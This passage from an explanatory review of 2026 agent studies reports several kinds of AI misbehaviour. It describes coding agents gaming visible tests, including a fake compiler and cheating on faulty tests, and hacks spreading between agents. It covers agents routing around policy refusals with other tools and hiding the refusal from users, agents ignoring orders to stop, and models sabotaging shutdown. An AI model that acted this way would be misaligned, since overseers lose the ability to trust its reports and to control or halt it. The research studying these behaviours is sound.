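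Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied this with 30 programming tasks. The smallest takes about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. When it has finished, the researchers run hidden tests that combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification already calls for these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The measure is

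gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points. In the cloud example, the visible tests might check that the bill has fallen and that backups are on, and a hidden test might try to restore Monday's file on Thursday. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", which is broader than the term's usual meaning.

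### Three search strategies

The researchers, who work at the company Weco AI, tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with models from several Chinese developers. An outer loop decided which version of the program the agent would work on next, using one of three strategies:

- **AIDE** is a tree search. It picks the most promising version so far and has the agent write a new draft, fix a bug or make an improvement. The agent sees the steps that led to that version but not the other branches.
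- **Linear** has the agent keep revising its latest version, and returns the last one.
- **Autoresearch** also follows a single line of revisions, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but differed on the hidden ones. Claude Code's gap between visible and hidden test scores was roughly 43 to 48 points with every strategy. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE, which uses tree search, and had its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, by contrast, had its largest gap with AIDE.

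The Linear strategy never chooses among finished versions, yet Claude Code's gap with it was about as large as with the other two strategies. Picking the highest-scoring version therefore cannot be the main cause of that agent's gap. Revising code in response to the visible tests may be enough to produce a gap, or the agent may write programs with this weakness from the start.

### What happens as the search continues

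Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap at each step of the search. They averaged the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of extreme results, and used the 90th percentile to track severe cases. The typical gap never closed, and it was largest for OpenCode during most of the search. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that clearly grew in the later steps. The typical gap increased late in the search with the AIDE and Linear strategies but stayed fairly flat with Autoresearch. Severe cases persisted throughout the search and often got worse.

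The gap between visible and hidden test scores can grow even as the program improves. If an agent goes from 60% to 100% on the visible tests and from 50% to 70% on the hidden ones, the gap triples from 10 to 30 points, which makes the visible score more misleading. The winner's curse also widens the gap without making the program worse. To show that longer search does harm, a study would have to find that the hidden score falls.

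The hidden-test score did fall in one run, in which the agent had to write a C compiler. At one point AIDE had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later produced a fake that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE chose it because it ranked versions by visible score. Stopping the search earlier would have produced a much better program.

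An earlier study by the same group, which the *SpecBench* paper includes as an appendix, found a steeper trend. Agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. The visible score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score measured how fast an AI model trained using the kernel. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

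Part of that increase would probably occur even with an honest agent. A task can count as a hack only if the agent achieves a visible gain, and longer searches achieve visible gains on more tasks. A kernel can also be genuinely faster but make no measurable difference to training if it accounts for little of the total time. The trend is still a good reason not to trust a visible score after a long search, but it overstates how much the agents cheated.

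The group tried interrupting the search to have the agent review its own history for signs of hacking. When these reviews followed every notable gain in the visible score, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimization contests. The researchers don't know why. The reviews added no new tests, so the agent was still working toward the same visible score.

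### Larger tasks and stronger models

The gap also grows with program size. The abstract of *SpecBench* reports that it rises by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The body gives the figure as 27 points at the 90th percentile, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

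Zhao and colleagues think the gap grows with task size because the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of features. Ten features can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, and tests of single features cover none of them. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the data. Some of the large tasks have few hidden tests; the database task has 11, so each failure adds about nine percentage points to the gap. Task size is also an imperfect proxy for search length, though the two often go together.

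Stronger models, as ranked by their scores on MMLU, had smaller gaps. MMLU is a general knowledge exam, so it is a crude guide to programming ability. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the visible tests, so a developer who switched to a cheaper, weaker model might see no change in the test report while the software got much worse.

This goes against the simplest version of the worry that more capable systems will find more exploits, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because a strong model can often write a program that really works. The comparison does not show what a strong model does when it can't write one.

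### What a gap reveals about the agent

An agent's program can do better on visible tests than on hidden ones because the agent gamed the tests or because it tried to write a good program and failed. Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked alone but not in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not use columns from a joined table. The researchers say this agent was not deliberately hacking.

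The researchers also added visible tests that combine features. If an agent can write the program but has no reason to make the parts work together, the extra tests should close the gap. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. For those tasks, the more likely explanation is that the agents could not do the work.

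Another C compiler gives an idea of how large the gap can be without gaming of the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had tuned it to the visible tests, so gaming them cannot explain this 14.5-point gap. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which the larger suite had never checked for. The median gap for compilers that agents wrote with AIDE was 55 points. Much of that gap therefore needs another explanation, but weak programming and overfitting could explain it as easily as cheating.

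Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, looked at the same question by reading individual solutions. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI 145 clearly stated programming problems and held back some of the tests. Across the three agents, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test, three used shortcuts that could not solve the problem in general, and two clearly cheated. Three more shortcut solutions passed all the hidden tests too. AI judges that read the code did better than hidden tests, and the best two made no mistakes on these problems, although the whole study contained only 12 cases for them to find.

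These problems are much shorter than the ones in *SpecBench*, so the proportions may not apply there. But the proportions are a reason to treat a gap as a measure of how much the tests mislead the developer, which matters whatever the cause, rather than as a count of dishonest agents.

Another nine problems in *EvilGenie* had faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. Codex cheated on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the 145 clear problems, Codex cheated on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on one. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the difference is large and suggests that these agents cheat mainly when honest work won't pass. If so, longer search is most dangerous on tasks that an agent cannot solve, because it gives the agent many more attempts to find another way to pass the tests.

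### Choosing among several agents' solutions

A developer can also give the same task to several agents and combine their answers. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether this filters out cheating. To get agents that cheat, they trained small open models on competition problems with a weak checker that accepts certain known exploits. They counted a solution as a hack only if it contained one of those exploits, passed the weak checker and failed a strict one. They inspected 400 such solutions by hand, and all were hacks. This definition avoids the ambiguity of a gap, but it misses every other kind of cheating.

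In the main test of how models choose between solutions, one cheating agent and three ordinary agents attempted the same problem. Another ordinary model then saw the four anonymous solutions, along with whether each had passed the weak checker, and wrote the final answer. Hu and colleagues looked only at problems where the cheating agent's solution had passed. When at least one ordinary solution had also passed, almost none of the final answers were hacks, whichever model wrote them. When no ordinary solution had passed, several models still submitted hacks, most often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

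This supports Drexler's point that refusing a bad plan is easy when there is a good substitute. That protection ends when only a cheating solution appears to solve the problem. The model combining the answers then has to reject the only solution that passes the tests, and some models don't.

A system that assigns work can make the problem worse. Hu and colleagues had models choose which of four agents should handle each task, based on the agents' earlier code and their records with the weak checker. Several of the models, though they did not cheat themselves, assigned tasks to the cheating agent more often than to an otherwise identical agent without the training.

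### Copying a hack, and trying again

Hu and colleagues also showed ordinary models solutions from a cheating agent that had passed the tests, then gave the models different problems. The table shows how often the models copied the cheat after seeing ten solutions from one such agent. The last column covers only problems where the model's first attempt failed and it could revise its code after seeing the errors.

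| Model | Hacks on first attempt | Hacks during retries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The six other models stayed below 1% on the first attempt. Ability alone does not explain the differences, because GPT-5.5 is a strong model and almost never copied the hack at first. But when it could keep trying after a failure, it copied the hack on about a quarter of the remaining problems. The two columns cover different sets of problems, and some of the retry figures varied a lot between repeats, so small differences mean little.

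The most useful comparison comes from another experiment, in which one model wrote a plan, a second wrote the code, and both could revise their work after seeing the checker's errors. When neither had learned to cheat, the coder produced hacks on at most 1% of problems, whichever of 13 models was used. When a cheating model wrote the plans, Llama 3.3 70B produced hacks on 16.0% of problems with one attempt and 40.9% with revisions. The second figure is inflated because more attempts give more chances to be caught cheating at least once. Even so, these results suggest that retrying can do a lot of harm once someone introduces an exploit, but does little before then.

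A short formula describes when a hack will spread. Suppose each agent sees k passing solutions from the previous agent, and a small share x of those solutions are hacks. Let θ be the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one hack among the k, and u the chance that it passes when it has seen none. The share of hacks among the next agent's passing solutions is then approximately

(kθ/u) · x.

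The agent sees kx hacks on average, and each leads it to cheat with probability θ. Dividing kxθ by u gives the new hacks as a share of solutions that pass. Hacks therefore spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. For example, if agents see five solutions and θ is 5%, kθ/u is 0.5 on problems that agents pass half the time, so hacks die out. On problems that agents pass only 20% of the time, it is 1.25, so hacks spread.

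The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Across the full set of problems, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks as solutions passed from agent to agent. On hard problems, hacks often persisted after the original cheating agent had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind became more common. Code comments justifying the hack also became more frequent and more persuasive.

### What reviewers catch

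Reading an agent's reasoning would have exposed some of these hacks. Hu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the cheating agents' written reasoning acknowledged the hack, left it out or presented it as legitimate. Although nobody had trained the models to conceal anything, their reasoning left out or disguised about 30% of hacks for two Qwen models and nearly all of them for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

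Reviewing the code worked better. When asked to check whether its own solution was genuine and resubmit it, every coder produced fewer hacks, though most still produced some. A separate reviewer that could accept or reject each solution blocked most hacks. Most reviewers let more hacks through if they knew the code had passed the weak checker, so a developer may do better to withhold that result. When the coder could revise rejected work, several reviewers reduced the hacks in the final output to zero or nearly zero.

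The strict reviewers, even those that let through almost no hacks, also rejected some genuine solutions. For the engineer, that could mean losing a sound plan for moving the archives because it resembled a bad one. This matters most when no other good solution is available, which is most likely on the hard problems where hacks do best.

### Searching for a better agent

An AI system can also search for better versions of the agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had an AI system rewrite the code of a research agent for eight days. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the system could change how the agent searched, what it remembered and how it checked its work. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, each of which scored higher than the best agent before it.

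The researchers then tested some of these agents on GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in the search. Each agent had 20 steps to speed up a kernel run in isolation. A kernel counted as a hack if it became more than 2% faster but then crashed when used to train a real model or kept less than half of its speedup there. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for one from the middle of the search and 32% for the last. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years also had a rate of 39%.

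The test used 38 combinations of kernel and training run, so these percentages represent 21, 15 and 12 hacks, and 15 for the human-designed agent. The difference of three between the last agent and the human-designed one could easily be chance, but the fall from 21 to 12 is less likely to be. As in the earlier kernel study, some of the cases counted as hacks may be honest work that didn't carry over to training. The result shows that a long search among agents can find one that hacks less, but not that an agent hacks less when it searches for longer, because every agent had the same 20 steps.

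In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search for agents that write secure code. In one version, the researchers examined the best agent's code and found that it was not secure, even though all its programs had appeared to work and resist attack. The agent had scored 100% on the 30 tasks used for the search, compared with 46.7% for the original agent. The researchers had isolated each test run and protected the scoring files, so the agent had not simply rewritten its own score. In another of their experiments, the agent with the best score on the search tasks succeeded on only 35.0% of 60 new tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original agent.

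The way each search decided which agents to keep may explain much of the contrast. In the Weco search, an agent saw one set of scores while it worked, but the system kept or discarded it based on its results on private data. An agent that exploited the visible scores would tend to do badly on the private data and be discarded. In the failed version of *Harmony Harness*, the system that rewrote the agent read the raw error messages from the 30 tasks, and it accepted any rewrite that did not reduce the share of working programs on those same tasks. It could therefore make progress by fitting the agent to those tests.

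The Weco search also averaged scores across machine learning, optimization problems and the design of other agents, so a trick that helped with only one of them would have raised the average less. The secure-coding search used only one kind of task, and its failed version accepted rewrites that did not increase the share of working programs.

Neither team changed only the scoring, so these explanations are unproven. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites reduced hacking. One rewrite added a standing reminder that private data would decide the score and that the agent should prefer robust solutions, and this alone might have been enough. The private scores were hidden from the working agents, but the system that rewrote those agents saw the scores after every attempt, so a much longer search might have started to exploit the private scores too.

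The main version of *Harmony Harness* is also evidence that choosing agents by their scores on the search tasks does not by itself explain why the other version failed. It chose agents the same way, yet success on the 60 new tasks rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. It scored working code and security separately and kept rewrites that improved whichever was lagging, with different weights for different lines of agents. It also had a step for replacing task-specific code with more general code. Yu and colleagues still recommend checking every such search, including their own, against security tests that the search has never used.

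## What agents do when their first plan is refused

An agent whose overseer has refused its plan should not look for another way to do the same thing, though a coding agent that fails a test should usually try something else. A refusal therefore directly tests steerability, because it shows whether the agent stops looking for alternatives when the overseer wants it to.

Suppose the agent on the cloud job tries to move the archives and the storage service times out. That is a technical fault, so the agent should try again or find another way to move them. If the company's system instead replies that nobody may move the archives until the audit is over, that is a prohibition, and the agent should leave them alone and report the refusal to the engineer. It can still suggest resizing the machines.

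Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by what the agent should do next. It should repeat the call after a temporary fault, correct the call if the message says what was wrong, and otherwise stop and tell the user. They put permission denials in the last group. But an agent may have only the wording of the message to tell a denial from a fault. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, read the code of three programs that run agents and found that all three pass refusals to the model in the same form as faults.

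Agents tend to notice error messages. In 1,920 trials with six models, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, compared with 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value.

### The effect of a helpful suggestion

Developers often add advice to error messages, such as the name of another tool that could do the job. This advice is useful after a fault, but it can also appear with a refusal. To see how agents respond in that case, Lian and colleagues wrote 43 scenarios about files, email, payments, cloud access, code and personal records. In each one, the agent's first tool call fails, and a second tool could achieve the same effect.

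The researchers varied the reason given for the failure (a policy refusal, a technical fault or none). In some runs a one-sentence hint named the second tool, and in others nothing pointed to it. Every refusal message included the policy and identified the host, the program running the agent, as the source of the refusal. The tools were simulated, and a script checked whether the agent used the second one in a way that would achieve the effect.

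The main study had 23,056 runs with nine inexpensive models. The table shows how often each model switched to the second tool in the 35 scenarios with everyday requests, when any hint was inside the failure message. Ideally, a model switches rarely after a refusal and often after a fault.

| Model | Refusal, no hint | Fault, no hint | Refusal with hint | Fault with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29% | 38% | 100% | 99% |
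| Kimi K2.6 | 30% | 67% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15% | 65% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 53% | 75% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3% | 17% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 21% | 46% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 55% | 17% | 62% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 6% | 27% | 3% | 43% |

Without a hint, every model switched plans less often after a refusal than after a fault. With a hint, seven of the nine models achieved the forbidden effect in 46% to 100% of runs, up from 3% to 30% without one. GPT-4o mini no longer distinguished between refusals and faults when given a hint.

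Obedience only partly explains the low figures in the first column. GPT-5.4 nano switched after only 3% of refusals, but also after only 17% of faults, so it often failed to find or try the second tool even when it should have. The two models that ignored the hint after a refusal also made less use of it after a fault. The right behavior is to switch rarely after refusals and often after faults. No model did both, though Kimi K3 came closest.

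When the failure message gave no reason, all nine models behaved much as they did after a fault. They apparently look for another way by default, and a clear refusal holds them back unless something else in the message encourages them to continue.

The agents were no more cautious when the action was more serious. Lian and colleagues rated 24 of the scenarios as high-risk, including ones about exporting all customer records or turning off a security check. With a hint, the nine models together achieved the forbidden effect in 62% of high-risk runs, 60% of medium-risk runs and 48% of low-risk runs. Without a hint, the high-risk figure was 20%. The hint didn't need to be persuasive. In tests on four models, a firm recommendation changed the rate by at most five percentage points compared with a neutral sentence, and GPT-6 Luna usually switched even when the message only mentioned a related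 tool.

These results may not apply to the strongest agents, because the models tested were cheap and three of them ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off. But GPT-6 Luna did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Luna, so newer models don't necessarily handle refusals better.

### Whether agents find the alternatives themselves

In the main study, the hint named the only tool that could achieve the effect, so an agent that used it might have been following the suggestion or concluded it was free to look for another route. A smaller test with real software distinguishes between these explanations. A user asked the agent to put a customer list in a folder that an outside company copies every night, and the host's policy blocked the action the agent would normally use.

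Without a hint, GPT-4o mini stopped in all ten runs and told the user about the policy. With a hint, it put the list in the folder in nine of ten runs. The hint named a tool, but in all nine runs the agent used a different one, which the policy didn't mention either. It then told the user that the job was done and left out the refusal. The hint seems to have worked by implying that the goal was still attainable.

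Two other models, with 20 runs each, behaved differently. In 21 of the 40 runs, the agent happened to start with a tool that the policy didn't cover, so it was never refused. In nine runs the agent was refused, and it didn't put the list in the folder afterwards. In the remaining ten, GPT-6 Luna read a note saying that an outside company had access to the folder and declined before trying anything.

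Agents can find alternatives to a forbidden action without help, but most of these models usually didn't after a plain refusal. Yudkowsky's argument about patched prohibitions would predict worse behavior from an agent that cares only about results. But one well-meant sentence made several of the models act much more like such an agent.

### Prohibiting effects instead of actions

The company in the file test wanted to keep customer data from outsiders, but its policy prohibited only one action. When Lian and colleagues extended the policy to every tool that could write to the folder, the customer list reached the folder in none of 60 runs. The wider policy prevented the leak but did not make the agent any more willing to accept a refusal. GPT-4o mini still tried another tool in all ten runs with a hint, and in none without one.

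Most real rules seem to be about actions. Lian and colleagues collected public policy files for Gemini CLI and found 468 rules that block commands. Of these, 437 identify the command by its opening words or by a pattern in its text. They also found 403 different refusal messages, at least 62 of which pointed the agent to another way to continue. Most of this advice was harmless, but some accompanied security rules.

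The researchers then tried several fixes on four of the models. The table shows the share of high-risk runs in which the agent achieved the forbidden effect after a refusal, and how often it recovered from a fault in the everyday scenarios.

| Change to the system | Forbidden effect achieved | Recovery from faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove hints from all failures | 18% | 34% |
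| Remove hints from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| Add a rule against workarounds to the agent's instructions | 39% | 71% |
| Label refusals and their scope more clearly | 44% | 77% |
| Have a second model approve each later call | 7% | 9% |
| Remove hints from refusals and remember the forbidden effect | 0% | 82% |

Removing hints from refusals has almost no downside because the host can distinguish its own refusals from other failures. The second model had to infer the difference from the same text the agent saw. Although its instructions allowed switching after a fault, it blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after faults, close to the 90% it blocked after refusals.

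With the last repair, the host records the effect it has refused and rejects any later call that would produce it. This design guaranteed zero forbidden effects in the experiment because the test software could always recognize them. The record never blocked a call in the 516 runs with faults, so the protection did not interfere with them. It blocked calls in 15% of the runs with refusals when hints were removed, compared with 61% when they remained.

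Recovery advice may matter less to stronger agents. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such advice with a neutral reminder after tool faults. In the three main comparisons, advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0 and +1.1 percentage points, though missing results leave the last two inconclusive. Revised advice later helped GPT-4o mini, but the two other models already completed every recoverable task.

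The engineer with the cloud bill could forbid the agent from changing how long the company keeps backups, or she could forbid anything that would make last week's files unrecoverable. The second rule also covers workarounds she hasn't thought of, but it is much harder to enforce because the company would have to predict how each change would affect its backups, perhaps by testing it on a copy.

### Restrictions that look like faults

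Many restrictions come with no explanation. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks at three levels of security, running each combination three times. At the strictest level, agents had no administrator rights, could reach only certain websites and could write to only a few folders. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they encountered them only as ordinary system errors.

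Seven tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that ended unusually early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. Davidovich and colleagues also read 200 restricted runs by one agent on two tasks to find out why they cost about three times as much as unrestricted runs. They attributed 97% of the extra cost to workarounds, in which the agent gave up on a blocked route and got what it needed another way.

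This is not disobedience, because the tasks were legitimate and giving up early would have been the wrong response. Each task had at least one solution that respected the limits, though the researchers had to find 32 of those solutions themselves. The study does show that when an overseer gives no reason for a restriction, the agent will probably treat it as an obstacle, as the models in Lian and colleagues' scenarios did.

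Agents may also have been less likely to retry when an error looked final. About 62% of the blocked network requests went to a destination that the system had already blocked in the same run. There were no repeat attempts after errors that described an action as not permitted or a folder as read-only. This is weak evidence about the agents' own choices, because package installers often retry automatically and probably made some of the repeated network requests.

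The impossible tasks are closer to real prohibitions, because the honest response was to report that the work could not be done. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure how often agents did so. One task required agents to count the contents of a dataset they could not download, and 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number. Davidovich and colleagues describe one of these runs, in which the agent had never obtained the data and may have remembered the answer from training.

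### Agents that stopped and reported

Agents did much better when both the refusal and the warning about the alternative were clear. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave tasks to Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). In one set of tasks, the approved service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described an older route that would have worked but was marked "do not use". The agents stopped and reported the refusal in 44 of 45 runs. In the other run, OpenCode sent one request by the older route and disclosed it as a check.

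With only forty-five runs, the true failure rate could still be around one in ten, but the result is far below the rates of 46% to 100% in Lian and colleagues' scenarios. Dhuri's agents included stronger models, and their documentation discouraged the alternative, while the hints in Lian and colleagues' scenarios recommended it. Either difference could explain the gap, and neither study tested the two separately.

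Dhuri also tested agents with an expired credential, a destructive shortcut, and files containing an instruction to send a credential elsewhere. In some runs, a filter in front of the service blocked forbidden requests. Agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 filtered runs, which include those with the older route. OpenCode was the agent in all five, and the filter blocked every request. In one run, the agent made seven such requests before it reported that it lacked the required confirmation. In 28 of the 45 runs where the credential for a job had expired or didn't fit, agents asked a person before doing anything destructive.

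Some runs included a one-page file of rules, to test whether written rules control an agent. Agents attempted forbidden requests in three of the 45 filtered runs without the file and two of the 45 with it, which is too few to show a difference. Because of a mistake in the launch script, Dhuri also never observed either group without the filter on these tasks. The rules may have affected one behavior. OpenCode used a credential that nobody had given it for the job in all five runs without a file and in four of five with a file of neutral text. With the rules, which prohibited this, the credential never reached the service, though the filter blocked one attempt.

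### Requests to leave and orders to stop

A company may want an agent to leave a system or to stop a job already under way. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested both. In the first test, the agent had a working login to a server and had to check its free disk space. When it connected, it received a notice that the server did not allow automated access, with a request that AI agents disconnect and tell their operators.

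Four models withdrew without running a command in 66 of 80 runs after seeing a notice. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in every run, GPT-4o in 15 of 20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, usually failed to connect properly, so its results are weak evidence. No agent withdrew in 176 runs with a milder notice that allowed them to continue, so the presence of a notice alone doesn't explain the withdrawals.

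Withdrawing is not always the more steerable response. In a smaller experiment, the agent's instructions included a claim that the server's owner had authorized the check. GPT-4o proceeded in four runs out of five, while GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. GPT-4o was doing what its overseer wanted if the owner really had given permission, but withdrawing was safer if someone had invented it. So an agent needs to know who is entitled to refuse, as well as what a refusal means.

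Stopping partway through a task was harder. Munirathinam had agents run several harmless checks on a server and, after the first or second command, ordered them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 runs. When the order appeared at the end of a command's output, they never mentioned it. When it was a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 runs but finished the checks anyway, running about two and a half more commands on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least likely of the four models to withdraw at login, stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the order in the command output. An agent's response to one kind of refusal may therefore be a poor predictor of its response to another.

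These were older models doing a short task, and finishing two harmless checks before reporting back is much milder than resisting shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites 2025 tests by Schlatter and colleagues, with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. They did so in up to 97% of runs, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

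Munirathinam also tested a program that could stop an agent without its cooperation. The program monitored the results of the agent's tool calls and ended the run as soon as an order to halt appeared. It worked in all 120 runs across six models, while a request alone stopped 28 of 120 runs on the same task, 20 of them by Gemini. The perfect result follows from the design, as it did with the memory of forbidden effects. The method applies only to agents running inside software that the operator controls, and it can't undo what the agent has already done.

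## Whether longer deliberation makes models follow instructions better

Thinking for longer might have improved the behavior of the agents that worked around a refusal, or that acknowledged an order to stop and then carried on. It might also have led them to find more reasons to ignore the rule.

A model can deliberate by writing one longer chain of reasoning before it answers (sequential scaling) or by writing several answers and choosing one (best-of-n, a form of parallel scaling). On the cloud job, an agent might reason for ten pages and propose one plan, or write twelve short plans and discard any that break the engineer's rules. In a single chain, each step builds on earlier ones, so misreading a rule can make every later step wrong. A mistake in one independent answer doesn't carry over to the others, but best-of-n also needs a way to pick the right one. Most studies test only longer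 chains, and their results may not apply to choosing among several answers.

### Longer reasoning and simple rules

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on 420 math problems, from primary school exercises to competition questions. Each problem came with one to three rules about the form of the answer that a program could check, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed every rule on only 50.7% of the problems.

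Fu and colleagues sorted three of the models' answers by length of reasoning and found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. Problem difficulty could explain this, because models probably think longer about hard problems and also broke more rules on them. To test length directly, the researchers added the word "Wait" whenever a small DeepSeek model was about to stop reasoning, up to eight times. The share of rules it followed on primary school problems fell steadily with each addition.

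Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, controlled for difficulty by sampling five answers to the same question and ranking them by length of reasoning. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longer attempts were less accurate. But when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, the results were mixed, and accuracy sometimes rose. In the longest attempts, models tried every arrangement and questioned their own deductions. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that a model is already struggling, rather than the cause of its failure.

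Training for reasoning also reduced compliance in every case Fu and colleagues tested. They trained four small Qwen models on math problems by having them imitate long solutions, rewarding correct answers, or both. In the largest drop, the share of problems on which a model obeyed all the rules fell from 16.0% to 7.6%. None of the models started above 16.0%, so the experiment can't show how much compliance a more obedient model would lose.

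In another experiment, they limited how much the small DeepSeek model could write during training. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it obeyed all the rules on 80 of the 420 problems, up from 72 before training. With a limit of about 8,000, it obeyed them on only 60. However, its average score on a set of difficult math tests was 40% with the longer limit and 29% with the shorter one.

Repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B obeyed all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. Compliance improved even though the researchers had lengthened the reasoning before adding the reminder. This fits their suggestion that long reasoning hurts compliance by putting too much text between the instruction and the answer. An agent on a long job might also benefit from seeing the engineer's rules again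 before each change.

A developer could also ask for less reasoning, but the model might not comply. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites studies in which models kept reasoning despite an instruction to "answer directly".

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran the same models with reasoning on and off to separate the effect of reasoning from that of training. The test was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with rules that a program can check. With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which a model followed every rule fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points for each of five Qwen3 models. Of four Hunyuan models from Tencent, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and one did not change.

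These averages combine larger gains and losses. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models did 5.3 points better on rules that require counting or coordinating the whole answer, and 8.5 points worse on rules about exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Longer final answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake, seem to explain much of the loss. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss was only about 2 points. If the pattern holds for agents, more reasoning could help an agent find a 20% saving across dozens of settings but would not help it enter the exact retention period the engineer specified.

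### Shutdown, values and honesty

A model has no obvious reason to resist a rule about commas, but Gema and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions about matters that could set them against an overseer. In one question, the model's developers had built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which had to say whether it was okay with that. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers to such questions that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% or 72% for DeepSeek R1.

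This is weak evidence that longer reasoning makes models resist shutdown. The researchers focused on these questions because the trends were clear, while most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy results. Claude Sonnet 4's longer reasoning often included the question of whether its preference for continuing was real or simulated, and nobody tested whether it would act on that preference. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave worse answers with reasoning than without it, but reasoning for longer made little further difference.

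Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether models' advice matched the values they claimed to hold. They wrote 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for guidance. For each scenario, a model first said which of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, the advice should encourage or discourage. It then gave advice immediately and, in a separate run, after four steps of written reasoning. Another model judged which values the advice expressed. A score of 1 means that the advice matched the stated values perfectly, and random labels score about 0.3. The table shows the results on 500 scenarios:

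| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

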